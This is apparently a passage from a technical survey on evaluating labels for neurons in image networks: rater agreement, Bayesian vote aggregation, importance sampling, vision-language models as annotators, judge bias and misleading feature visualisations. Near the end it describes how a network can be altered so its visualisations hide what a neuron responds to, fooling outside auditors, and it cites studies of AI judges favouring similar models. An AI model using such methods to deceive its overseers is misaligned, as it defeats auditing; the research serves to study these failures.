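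The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.274 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.191 for the transformer labels. To study the errors, the researchers ran a separate test on ten ResNet-50 neurons, using ImageNet classes with little ambiguity as attributes. Nine workers judged each of 600 pictures per neuron, and kappa rose to 0.395. When three of the researchers judged 150 pictures per neuron, kappa was 0.774.

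Both groups rated the same attributes, so ambiguity can't explain why agreement was 0.395 among the workers and 0.774 among the researchers. Replacing the workers with researchers removed more than 60 per cent of the shortfall from perfect agreement. Some of that gain probably came from the researchers taking more care, and some from habits the three of them shared as colleagues.

The drop in kappa from 0.395 in the test to 0.274 and 0.191 in the main study is harder to explain. Some labels were unclear or meaningless, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", so workers could not reliably pick out matching pictures. But rare attributes also lower kappa, even when the label is clear. If workers err on 19 per cent of pictures, kappa is about 0.38 when half the pictures show the attribute and 0.18 when a tenth do.

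*Beyond Top Activations* estimates that workers err on about 23 per cent of pictures, which is more than their agreement would suggest. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, the workers' kappa of 0.395 would imply an error rate of at most 19 per cent. Workers may have made the same mistakes on the same pictures, or their errors may have been mostly in one direction. They may also have agreed on the right answer where ImageNet's label was wrong, which would count as an error because the study treated those labels as correct. The paper acknowledges that some of them are wrong.

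### Why errors matter more for rare attributes

Suppose an attribute appears in 1 per cent of 10,000 images, and a worker mislabels 23 per cent of images, whether or not they show the attribute. The worker correctly ticks 77 of the 100 images that show it but also ticks 2,277 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 3 per cent of the ticks are right.

Errors on this scale can make a perfect label look almost worthless. If a neuron responds equally strongly to every image with the attribute and to nothing else, the true correlation is 1, but the correlation calculated from this worker's ticks would be about 0.13. A worker who erred on only 1 per cent of pictures would still lower it to 0.70, because they would make 99 false ticks and 99 correct ones.

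### Combining the votes

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. With three independent workers, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens with probability:

3η²(1 − η) + η³

Here η is the error rate of one worker. If η is 0.23, the majority vote is wrong on about 13 per cent of pictures. In the example, that gives 87 correct ticks and about 1,330 false ones. Nine workers would reduce the error to 3.5 per cent at three times the cost, but would still produce about 350 false ticks and only 97 correct ones.

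A majority vote ignores how rare the attribute is. If almost no pictures show a crosswalk, two ticks out of three are more likely to be two mistakes than two correct sightings. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses Bayesian aggregation, which starts from the probability that the attribute is present before anyone votes, called the prior. The votes then change the odds:

odds after voting = odds before voting × ((1 − η) / η)ʸ⁻ⁿ

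Here y is the number of yes votes and n the number of no votes. With an error rate of 23 per cent, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same amount. A prior of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. The table shows the resulting probabilities, with a prior of 50 per cent for comparison.

| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior | Probability with a 50% prior |
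|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 | absent | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2 | present | 15% | 77% |
| 3 | present | 66% | 97% |

The researchers use these probabilities directly in the correlation instead of rounding them to yes or no, so a picture with two ticks counts a little towards the attribute and one with three ticks counts much more.

They tried two kinds of prior. One was 5 per cent for every picture, though values between 2 and 20 per cent worked about equally well in the test. The other varied from picture to picture and came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. For example, if SigLIP gives a street scene a 50 per cent chance of containing a crosswalk and a picture of a cake a 1 per cent chance, two ticks raise those chances to 77 per cent and about 3 per cent.

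The formula assumes that workers err independently and equally often on every picture. If three workers mistake a zebra's stripes for a crosswalk, their votes count as three separate pieces of evidence. An alternative model in which some pictures are harder than others did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine votes are too few to estimate how hard a picture is.

In *DECODE* (2026), majority voting among experts also gave better labels than any single expert. The experts disagreed mostly about borderline cases, so the paper recommends sending only those to additional experts and recording each decision for later use. For neuron labels, that would mean collecting extra votes on the picture with two ticks, not on the one with none.

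### Choosing which pictures to rate

Paying one worker to judge all 50,000 images for a single label would cost about $200, and paying three would cost $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain very few images that fit the label. If 1 per cent of images fit, a sample of 180 contains about two of them on average, and about one sample in six contains none.

Importance sampling draws the most informative pictures more often, then corrects for the uneven sampling. These are the pictures that contribute most to the correlation, positively or negatively. For an attribute found in 1 per cent of pictures, the standardised value of cᵢ is about 9.9 when the attribute is present and −0.1 when it is absent. At the same level of activation, a picture with the attribute contributes 99 times as much as one without it.

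Nobody knows in advance which pictures show the attribute, so the researchers let SigLIP estimate it. They then drew pictures from this mixture:

q(x) = 0.8 s(x) + 0.2 p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of drawing picture x at random from the dataset, and s(x) is a probability proportional to the picture's estimated contribution. When calculating the correlation, the researchers multiplied each picture's contribution by a weight, p(x)/q(x). A picture that was ten times as likely to be selected as under random sampling therefore counts one-tenth as much. The random share gives pictures that SigLIP misses a chance of selection and caps each picture's weight at five.

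The benefit of importance sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the attribute. In a simulation with 180 pictures and no rater errors, the average error for attributes that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly was 68 per cent of the true correlation with random sampling and 9 per cent with importance sampling. For attributes that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was about 27 per cent with either method.

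According to *Beyond Top Activations*, importance sampling cuts the number of pictures needed about 13-fold, and Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of votes needed per picture about threefold. Together they cut the cost of the whole study about fortyfold, from about $90,000 with random sampling and majority votes to $2,160 at the same accuracy.

The estimates are still rough for individual neurons. With 180 pictures and three workers, the expected error was about 20 per cent of the true correlation when using a SigLIP prior and 25 per cent when using the fixed prior. That is accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but often not accurate enough to choose between two similar labels for one neuron.

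### How the automatic labels scored

Linear Explanations scored highest in both networks, whichever way the researchers combined the votes. The table gives the average correlation for each method.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
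| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

With the fixed prior, the small lead over CLIP-Dissect on the transformer could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Linear Explanations did well because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activation. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA focus on the strongest activations, which often made their labels too specific. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the transformer's, but it gave the best labels for some neurons, including "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature".

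Even the best average correlation, about 0.21 over the two networks, means that the label accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Worker errors do not fully explain the low score, since Linear Explanations scored just 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP did all the judging. Many ResNet-50 neurons are polysemantic, so no single attribute can describe them well. One, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. Several transformer neurons were much easier to describe. One seemed to respond only to mountain goats, and its label scored above 0.5.

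The ranking also agrees with a test without raters. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Labels from Linear Explanations led to the best detectors in all three collections, although the lead over CLIP-Dissect was negligible in one.

### When to use people, machines or both

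The researchers also estimated correlations with SigLIP alone. In the test with ten neurons, this was about as accurate as using 800 human ratings per label, or 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's prior. They recommend using SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 ratings per label, combining human ratings with SigLIP's prior between 100 and 1,000, and using only human ratings above that. At 0.4 cents per rating, the thresholds are 40 cents and $4 per label. The main study collected 540 ratings per label, which is in the range where a combination works best.

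These thresholds make sense if human errors are partly random and machine errors are not. Extra votes gradually cancel random errors, but rerunning SigLIP on the same input produces the same output. A SigLIP prior is therefore useful when votes are few, but it can bias the result when there are enough votes to do without it.

The thresholds probably favour the machine, because the test used ImageNet classes with little ambiguity. SigLIP recognised the attributes of about half the neurons in the ResNet-50 layer almost perfectly, but did little better than chance for about a tenth. Human ratings may be worth buying, on a much smaller budget, for those attributes and for specialised ones such as tissue types.

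Human ratings also cost more when the task is harder. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a study in which participants had to use five pictures to work out what a feature responds to, then predict its responses to others. Two features took them 25 minutes on average. Even at the $12 an hour that Mechanical Turk workers earned for ticking pictures, one person's answer would cost $2.50 per feature.

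In a mixed design, people should vote before they see the machine's answer. One expert in *DECODE* looked at the machines' consensus before examining the examples, and later had to correct three labels because of it. *Beyond Top Activations* avoids this problem by adding SigLIP's estimate only after the workers have voted.

### Vision-language models as annotators

SigLIP only scores how well a picture matches a text. Vision-language models can also follow instructions and answer questions about a picture, so they could do the worker's task directly. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests they can do this well for familiar attributes, but their errors differ from human ones.

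Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, had versions of Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, list the objects in two large photograph collections. This cost as little as a thousandth as much as human annotation, and the quality was about 50 to 80 per cent of the human level. The model did well on common or distinctive objects such as cars and guitars, and badly on ambiguous ones such as "mask", "tape" and "marker". The object names were part of the problem, and making them more precise improved the tags. Machine raters may likewise need neuron labels that are more precise than a single word.

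The form of the question also affected the answers. When the model chose from a list of objects, it found 94 per cent of those present in one collection, but only 68 per cent of its choices were right. When it answered a separate yes-or-no question for each object, it found 90 per cent, and 77 per cent of its yes answers were right. Separate questions are therefore better for rating rare attributes, where false positives do the most damage, but they took about 14 times as much computing time.

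For some objects in the harder collection, networks trained on the machine's tags outperformed those trained on human tags. Xie and colleagues attribute this mainly to human mistakes.

Adding machine raters helps less than adding people if the machines make the same mistakes. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, asked three small vision-language models whether photographs showed attributes such as a person's hair colour. For the five attributes on which the models agreed most, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, well above the crowd workers' kappas for neuron labels. The researchers then examined pictures where all three models had marked an attribute as present and the original human annotator had marked it as absent.

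| Attribute | Fleiss' kappa among the models | Share of 50 checked pictures where the models were right |
|---|---|---|
| Spectators | 0.64 | 70% |
| Age group | 0.69 | 64% |
| Partly visible face | 0.58 | 40% |
| Hair colour | 0.65 | 22% |
| Gender | 0.68 | 18% |

The models often ticked statues, dolls and drawings of people, but the researchers took the instructions to mean living people and did not count these. Votes from three models for the same statue are hardly better evidence than one vote, and Bayesian aggregation would be far too confident if it treated them as independent. The models were right about most of the disputed pictures for spectators and age group, so the human annotators made mistakes too.

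Larger models can come much closer to human judgement. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 written descriptions correctly identified the contents of visual puzzles, and agreed with human annotators on 92.8 per cent of them (kappa 0.86). Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4 per cent. GPT-5.2 differed from the humans on about 75 descriptions and from Claude on about 27, so Claude must have agreed with GPT-5.2 on at least 48 of the 75. Either the humans were wrong in many of those cases or the two models make some of the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement alone.

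Machine judges are most reliable when differences are large. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a score for how similar a neuron's top-activating images are to one another. The researchers compared it with 1,000 answers from Mechanical Turk workers, who saw images from two neurons and chose the more consistent set. The score matched the workers' choice 93.5 per cent of the time when the two neurons' scores were far apart, but only 55.7 per cent when they were close, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

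High agreement on individual pictures doesn't guarantee similar scores for labels. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when features of a language model would be active. They gave the same answer 97.3 per cent of the time, but the scores calculated from their answers had a correlation of only 0.74. The same could happen with pictures, because a few different answers can change a score considerably when an attribute is rare.

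Replacing people with a machine can also change a study's conclusions. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, compared a vision-language model with human annotators. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. It did worse at counting objects and at spotting whether a reflection had disappeared. When its ratings replaced the human ones, every main comparison kept its direction, but one difference shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

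Rankings are less sensitive to such errors than absolute scores. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images from three feature visualisation methods for 100 features, without knowing which method had made each image. All six gave the same method the highest score. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a jury of vision-language models to judge edited photographs and recommends treating the scores only as rankings for now.

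### When similar models write and judge labels

Even rankings can be wrong if the scoring model favours one labelling method. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), vision-language models propose labels for neurons in ResNet-50 and other networks, CLIP helps choose among them, and SigLIP scores the result. CLIP and SigLIP were both trained to match pictures with text, so they may make the same mistakes. If both confuse window blinds with crosswalks, CLIP could pick "crosswalk" for a neuron that detects blinds, and SigLIP would give that wrong label a high score.

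*Beyond Top Activations* has a similar problem in its automatic evaluation. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to find labels, and the evaluation used the same model to check whether pictures showed them. Linear Explanations scored 0.241 on ResNet-50, but a version that used the dataset's own labels instead of SigLIP scored 0.179, below CLIP-Dissect (0.190) and INVERT (0.187). The shared model may explain part of this gap, although the two versions may also have chosen from different sets of concepts. On the transformer, the version without SigLIP still beat every competing method, scoring 0.270 against 0.185 for CLIP-Dissect.

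The human study reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the second prior also came from a SigLIP model. On the transformer, switching from the fixed prior to SigLIP's widened Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect from 0.008 to 0.088. This may reflect a bias toward labels written with SigLIP, but MAIA's score also more than doubled, and MAIA did not use SigLIP to write its labels. The fixed-prior results are safer evidence, and they support a smaller lead.

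Language models can be biased when they judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This inflates the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares nine judges with 39 other models and finds that each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges also favour models trained on the judge's own output, and that this bias is hard to detect in subjective questions. Deciding whether "animal face" describes a set of pictures better than "brown fur" is also partly subjective.

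*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how judges and people scored answers from three language models, two of which belonged to the same families as some of the judges. After allowing for differences in quality, it found no sign that judges preferred their own family. Using a judge from another family is still a sensible precaution, but it can't rule out errors that all the models share.

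Machine scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined public data for testing labels of language-model features. A simple rule that ignored the label and used only clues left by how researchers had assembled the examples predicted the correct answers better than language models that had read the label. The paper recommends reporting the best such rule's result next to every score. For image neurons, shuffled labels could serve as the baseline, as with BERTScore. If they score almost as well as the correct labels, the judge is responding to something other than whether the label fits the neuron.

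In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out that when one model writes a label and another uses it to predict activations, the score depends on the feature and both models. A low score could mean that the feature has no clear theme, that the first model's label doesn't describe the theme, or that the second model applied the label incorrectly. People could help tell these causes apart by writing their own label for a low-scoring neuron and giving it to the same second model.

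A neuron's measured activations provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the label. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given the 20 top-activating images of a neuron and predicted which new pictures would activate it. Its predictions matched the measured activations clearly better than random guesses. Having people do the same task with the same pictures would show directly whether a machine predicts a neuron's activations better than they do.

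*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking whether an AI system can reproduce earlier human findings is a flawed test, partly because the system may have memorised them. The taxonomy of InceptionV1 neurons has been online since 2020, so a language model that calls one of these neurons a "curve detector" may only be repeating what it has read. A newly trained network would be a fairer test, because no labels for its neurons exist yet.

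## How do the images shown and the annotator's expectations bias a label?

Raters, whether people or machines, can judge a label only against the pictures they see. If those pictures are unrepresentative, or if the raters expect a certain kind of answer, they may agree on a label that doesn't fit the neuron. The direct test would be to change one of these conditions and compare the labels people write for the same neuron in an image model. Most of the available evidence is less direct and comes from automatic labels, language models, or experiments in which people predict a neuron's responses without naming anything.

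### The probing dataset

A stripe detector will look like a crosswalk detector if the probing dataset has many crosswalks but no window blinds. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of effect for automatic labels in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, two parts of the Broden collection. Sixty neurons received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The two sets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K images.

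Some of these conflicts come from weak labels. One neuron matched "tent" in ADE20K with a score of 0.042, barely above the cut-off of 0.04, but matched "bus" in Pascal with 0.279. Other conflicts could come from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things, if each dataset reveals a different one. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off on the other.

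The best evidence on labels written by people comes from a study of a language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Across four collections of sentences, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

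Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset similar to the network's training data. Such a dataset suits a label meant to explain the network's usual behaviour, but it won't reveal a response to window blinds if the training data contain none. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Different annotators should label each one, because someone who has just written "crosswalk" is likely to look for crosswalks again. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a label on data not used to produce it, which researchers can do even with a single dataset by setting some images aside. Otherwise, a label could score well by describing accidental features of a few pictures.

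### Only the strongest responses

People who have seen a neuron's top images understand its weaker responses poorly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited more than 1,900 crowd workers to study 767 neurons in nine networks. Workers saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the new photographs also came from the two extremes, workers who had seen natural reference images were right about 80 per cent of the time.

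The researchers then repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, even though an activation at the 99th percentile is still strong. About 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would activate the neuron more, and an annotator typically sees between ten and 60 of these.

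One possible explanation is that the weaker responses have a different cause, which would make the reference images irrelevant to them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak with a smooth tail, with no separate group of very strong responses. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because responses to two kinds of image could overlap to form a single smooth peak. Researchers also can't avoid the problem by choosing neurons that seem easy to understand, because accuracy in the easy test did not reliably predict how much it would drop in the harder one.

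This experiment measured predictions rather than labels, but annotators who see the same narrow set of images will probably write labels that are too specific. Sampling images from the whole range of activation, as Gorton and Cammarata did for InceptionV1, remedies this.

Images that activate the neuron least can help too. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, reports that people predicted responses correctly 73 per cent of the time after seeing one strongly activating photograph, and 91 per cent after seeing nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Showing more images and adding weakly activating ones both tended to improve accuracy. But weakly activating images may not help annotators choose between similar labels. For example, a picture of a cake that leaves the neuron inactive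 is consistent with both "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines".

### Cropping and highlighting

Highlighting shows annotators where a neuron responded, but the size of the highlighted region depends on a threshold the researchers choose. Zhou and colleagues highlighted the top 0.5 per cent of positions for every neuron, whether it detects something common or rare.

Suppose a rule highlights 0.5 per cent of the dataset's total image area for each neuron. If a neuron responds to sky, and sky covers 10 per cent of the dataset, the highlights can cover at most a twentieth of the sky. Annotators may write "skyline" if the highlights fall mostly where the sky meets the rooftops. If another neuron responds to something that covers only 0.1 per cent of the dataset, at least four-fifths of its highlighted area must lie elsewhere. These examples follow from the rule and are not measured effects on human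 labels.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) provides the nearest experimental evidence. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the neuron more. Doing this well required knowing which part of the picture mattered. Some participants had first seen ordinary photographs that activated the neuron, while others had seen photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Participants were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time with every type of reference image, including optimised ones, so the blurring gave no substantial advantage. Showing annotators which part of an image activates a neuron may therefore not be enough for them to work out what the neuron responds to.

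Researchers could measure how much highlighting affects labels by showing separate groups of annotators the same pictures with different highlighting thresholds. If one group writes "skyline" and another, shown a larger highlighted region, writes "sky", the original label depended partly on the threshold.

### Instructions that assume one theme

Asking annotators for one theme can push them towards a vague or incomplete label, as the "plaid shirts and trees" neuron suggests. The evidence is mostly examples like this one, rather than comparisons of different instructions.

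Feature visualisation can also merge unrelated subjects into one image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron whose optimised image combined a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of the starting image. The neuron was in a fully connected layer, which doesn't apply the same filter across the image, so the example may not be typical of convolutional neurons.

Annotators who list themes should also mark which pictures fit each one. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with sentences and counted a pattern only if at least three of the ten sentences showed it. The marks make a forced theme easier to spot, because such a theme either leaves out many pictures or is so broad that it would fit almost any picture.

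### Seeing a label before judging

A rater who reads "crosswalk" before looking at the pictures may notice the stripes that fit and ignore the rest. In the Network Dissection study, Zhou and colleagues hid the source of each label but showed the label beside the pictures. Hiding the source prevents raters from favouring one source, but the label can still influence what they see.

The influence of seeing the algorithm's labels can't have been overwhelming, because the raters rejected most of them for the first layer. But the study has no comparison group that described the pictures before seeing the labels, so the size of the effect is unknown. The concern comes mainly from other annotation work, such as that of the expert in *DECODE*.

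Raters could write their own description before judging the proposed label. Labels swapped in from other neurons would again serve as a control. If raters accept 60 per cent of these swapped labels, much of the apparent success comes from suggestion or from labels vague enough to fit many neurons.

### The preference for object names

People may name an object when the neuron responds to its texture or shape, partly because object names come to mind more easily. This may be why one AlexNet neuron received the conflicting labels "windows" and "chequered", but the conflict doesn't show which label was right.

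The 2021 experiment with covered photographs shows why a preference for objects might go uncorrected. For each pair, three of the researchers noted which copy left more of the main object visible. A rule of always choosing that copy would have been right 63 per cent of the time. Participants who saw no reference images scored 60 per cent, and those who saw them scored only a few points more than the rule. On ImageNet photographs, the main object is thus a fairly good guess at what a neuron responds to, even for someone who has learned nothing about the neuron.

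The researchers could not determine whether participants followed this rule, because about a third of the pairs had no clear main object. They also compared participants' choices with several other simple rules. The closest match was a program that predicts where people look and selects the copy whose covered patch is less eye-catching. So participants may have relied partly on what attracted their attention.

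Researchers could counter annotators' preference for object names by asking about colour, texture and shape first, and by showing examples of texture words that annotators rarely use. They could also use pictures that show the object and its texture separately. If a "dog" neuron responds as strongly to a brown shaggy carpet as to a dog, the annotators named the wrong attribute.

### Do random combinations look meaningful too?

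Researchers who hope to find meaning in a neuron may see a theme in almost any set of pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, raised a related doubt by comparing single neurons with random combinations of neurons. If φᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x and vᵢ is a random weight, the response of a combination is:

r(x) = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x)

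Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random weighted combinations of neurons in the same layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. They collected the images with the highest responses for each, both in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole, not in individual neurons.

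This conclusion rests on the researchers' own inspection of a few examples, without blind raters or counts. Some of their descriptions were also so flexible that they fit many digits. They described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random combination as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by rotating a layer. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet and replaced each with a weighted combination of all 256. If f(x) is the list of original activations and Q is the rotation, the new activations are Qf(x). Multiplying by the transpose of Q recovers the original activations exactly:

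QᵀQf(x) = f(x)

The rotated layer therefore contains the same information, and later layers could use it to classify every image as before. Yet Network Dissection matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts to the rotated layer, when it should have matched about as many if random combinations of neurons were as meaningful as single neurons. Smaller rotations reduced the number less, and rotation also reduced it in copies of AlexNet trained on two other datasets.

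The researchers also retrained the later layers of one copy, with and without the rotation. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with it and 51.9 per cent without, so the network could learn its task about equally well from either version. The original neurons, however, matched human concepts far better.

Even so, some combinations looked convincing. The top images for one combination consistently showed heads, but its overlap with annotated heads over the whole dataset was worse than those images suggested. This helps reconcile the two studies, because the top images of a random combination can look as coherent as those of a neuron even when the combination's responses to the rest of the dataset fit the concept much less well. The 80 per cent figure is also limited, because it counts only concepts in Broden's vocabulary and doesn't show what people would have said about the combinations.

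Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a blind test with human annotators, again using sentences and BERT. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
| Top ten for a random combination | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
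| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Annotators saw a pattern in about a third of their individual judgements of these sets. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from these counts, is 0.70 for the neurons but only 0.14 for the random sets. Requiring two annotators to agree therefore removes many imaginary patterns, but not all.

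A pattern in the top examples does not distinguish a neuron from a random combination of neurons. The patterns in the combinations' top sentences were real, since annotators found them far more often than in random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the model gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences for any combination tend to resemble one another. A pattern in the top examples is therefore evidence that the model groups similar inputs, but not that the neuron represents that pattern.

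These percentages may not apply to image networks, where the rotation experiment found a large difference between neurons and combinations of neurons. Researchers can measure the rates for their own network by including both controls in a blind annotation study. Random sets of pictures show how often annotators see a theme by accident, and random combinations of neurons show how often a theme appears without a neuron that represents it.

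### Predicting responses without words

Experiments in which people predict a neuron's response avoid vocabulary problems, because nobody has to write a label. The table shows how often participants chose correctly between two pictures. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Study | What participants compared | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
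| Borowski and colleagues | two photographs from the extremes | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) | two partly covered copies of a photograph | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | two photographs from the extremes | not tested | lower than with photographs | about 80% |

The main comparison by Borowski and colleagues had only ten participants and one network, InceptionV1. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than laypeople. Accuracy was also similar for randomly chosen neurons and neurons hand-picked because they seemed easy to interpret. The 2023 study covered many more neurons and networks, so its figure of 80 per cent better indicates how well people can typically do on the easy version of the task.

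Participants in the 2021 experiment scored 60 per cent without any reference images, so the photographs being judged accounted for more than half of the advantage over guessing seen with reference images. A control group that sees no reference images is therefore essential. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which tests a newer image-generation method on 191 participants, also includes such a group.

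A program can replace the participants if the task mainly requires judging resemblance. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an image-similarity measure to choose the new photograph closest to any of the reference images. They compared its choices with participants' existing answers from the 2023 study. The match was best in early layers, where it reached 0.71 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1.

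Klindt and colleagues also grouped images by the activations they produced in a layer, and used each group to define a combination of neurons. The top images for these combinations were more alike than those for single neurons, even in untrained networks. Some resemblance is expected, because the method starts by grouping images that produce similar activations. The result in untrained networks shows that top images can be coherent even when the network has learned nothing.

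Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved the substitute with DreamSim, a similarity measure that had learned from human judgements. For each new photograph q, the program calculates:

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

Here s is the average similarity between q and a set of reference images. E₊ is the set that activates the neuron most, and E₋ is the set that activates it least. The program favours the photograph with the larger Δ and converts the difference between the two Δ values into a probability of being right. The neuron's score is the average of this probability over 20 tasks.

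These scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy for individual neurons, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the easy neurons and worst on the hard ones.

Because they did not have to pay people, the researchers could score more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance (0.5), apparently because its neurons depended strongly on colour. A score should therefore be compared with an untrained network's score as well as with chance.

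The program has no information about words or about how the network uses a neuron. It still closely matches people, which suggests that their success in the easy task depends mostly on how similar the pictures look.

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) tests how consistent a neuron's top images are by using a similarity model to find the odd one out among images. A second version measures how varied a set of neurons is, which is useful because a layer full of near-identical colour detectors could score well on consistency alone.

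None of these experiments tests a written label directly, but the task is easy to adapt. Researchers could give one group the reference pictures and another only the label, then have both predict the same responses. If the group with the label does worse, the label leaves out something that people could see in the pictures.

### When feature visualisations mislead

Optimised images can also misrepresent a neuron, and someone with access to the network can make them do so deliberately. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from generated images. The altered neuron copies the response of a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut detector when the input is a generated image. Visualising the altered neuron therefore produces a doughnut, although in photographs the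 neuron responds to feathers and not to doughnuts.

When the researchers altered the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A different method gave all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide from an outside auditor what its model does.

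Ordinary networks also process optimised images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues generated images for neurons in the last layer of an unaltered InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known class, and compared the activations these images produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs. Judged by these activations, an optimised "cat" image resembled cat photographs about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did through the first two-thirds of the network. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only last-layer neurons, so it is weaker evidence about optimised images for the early layers that Olah's team labelled.

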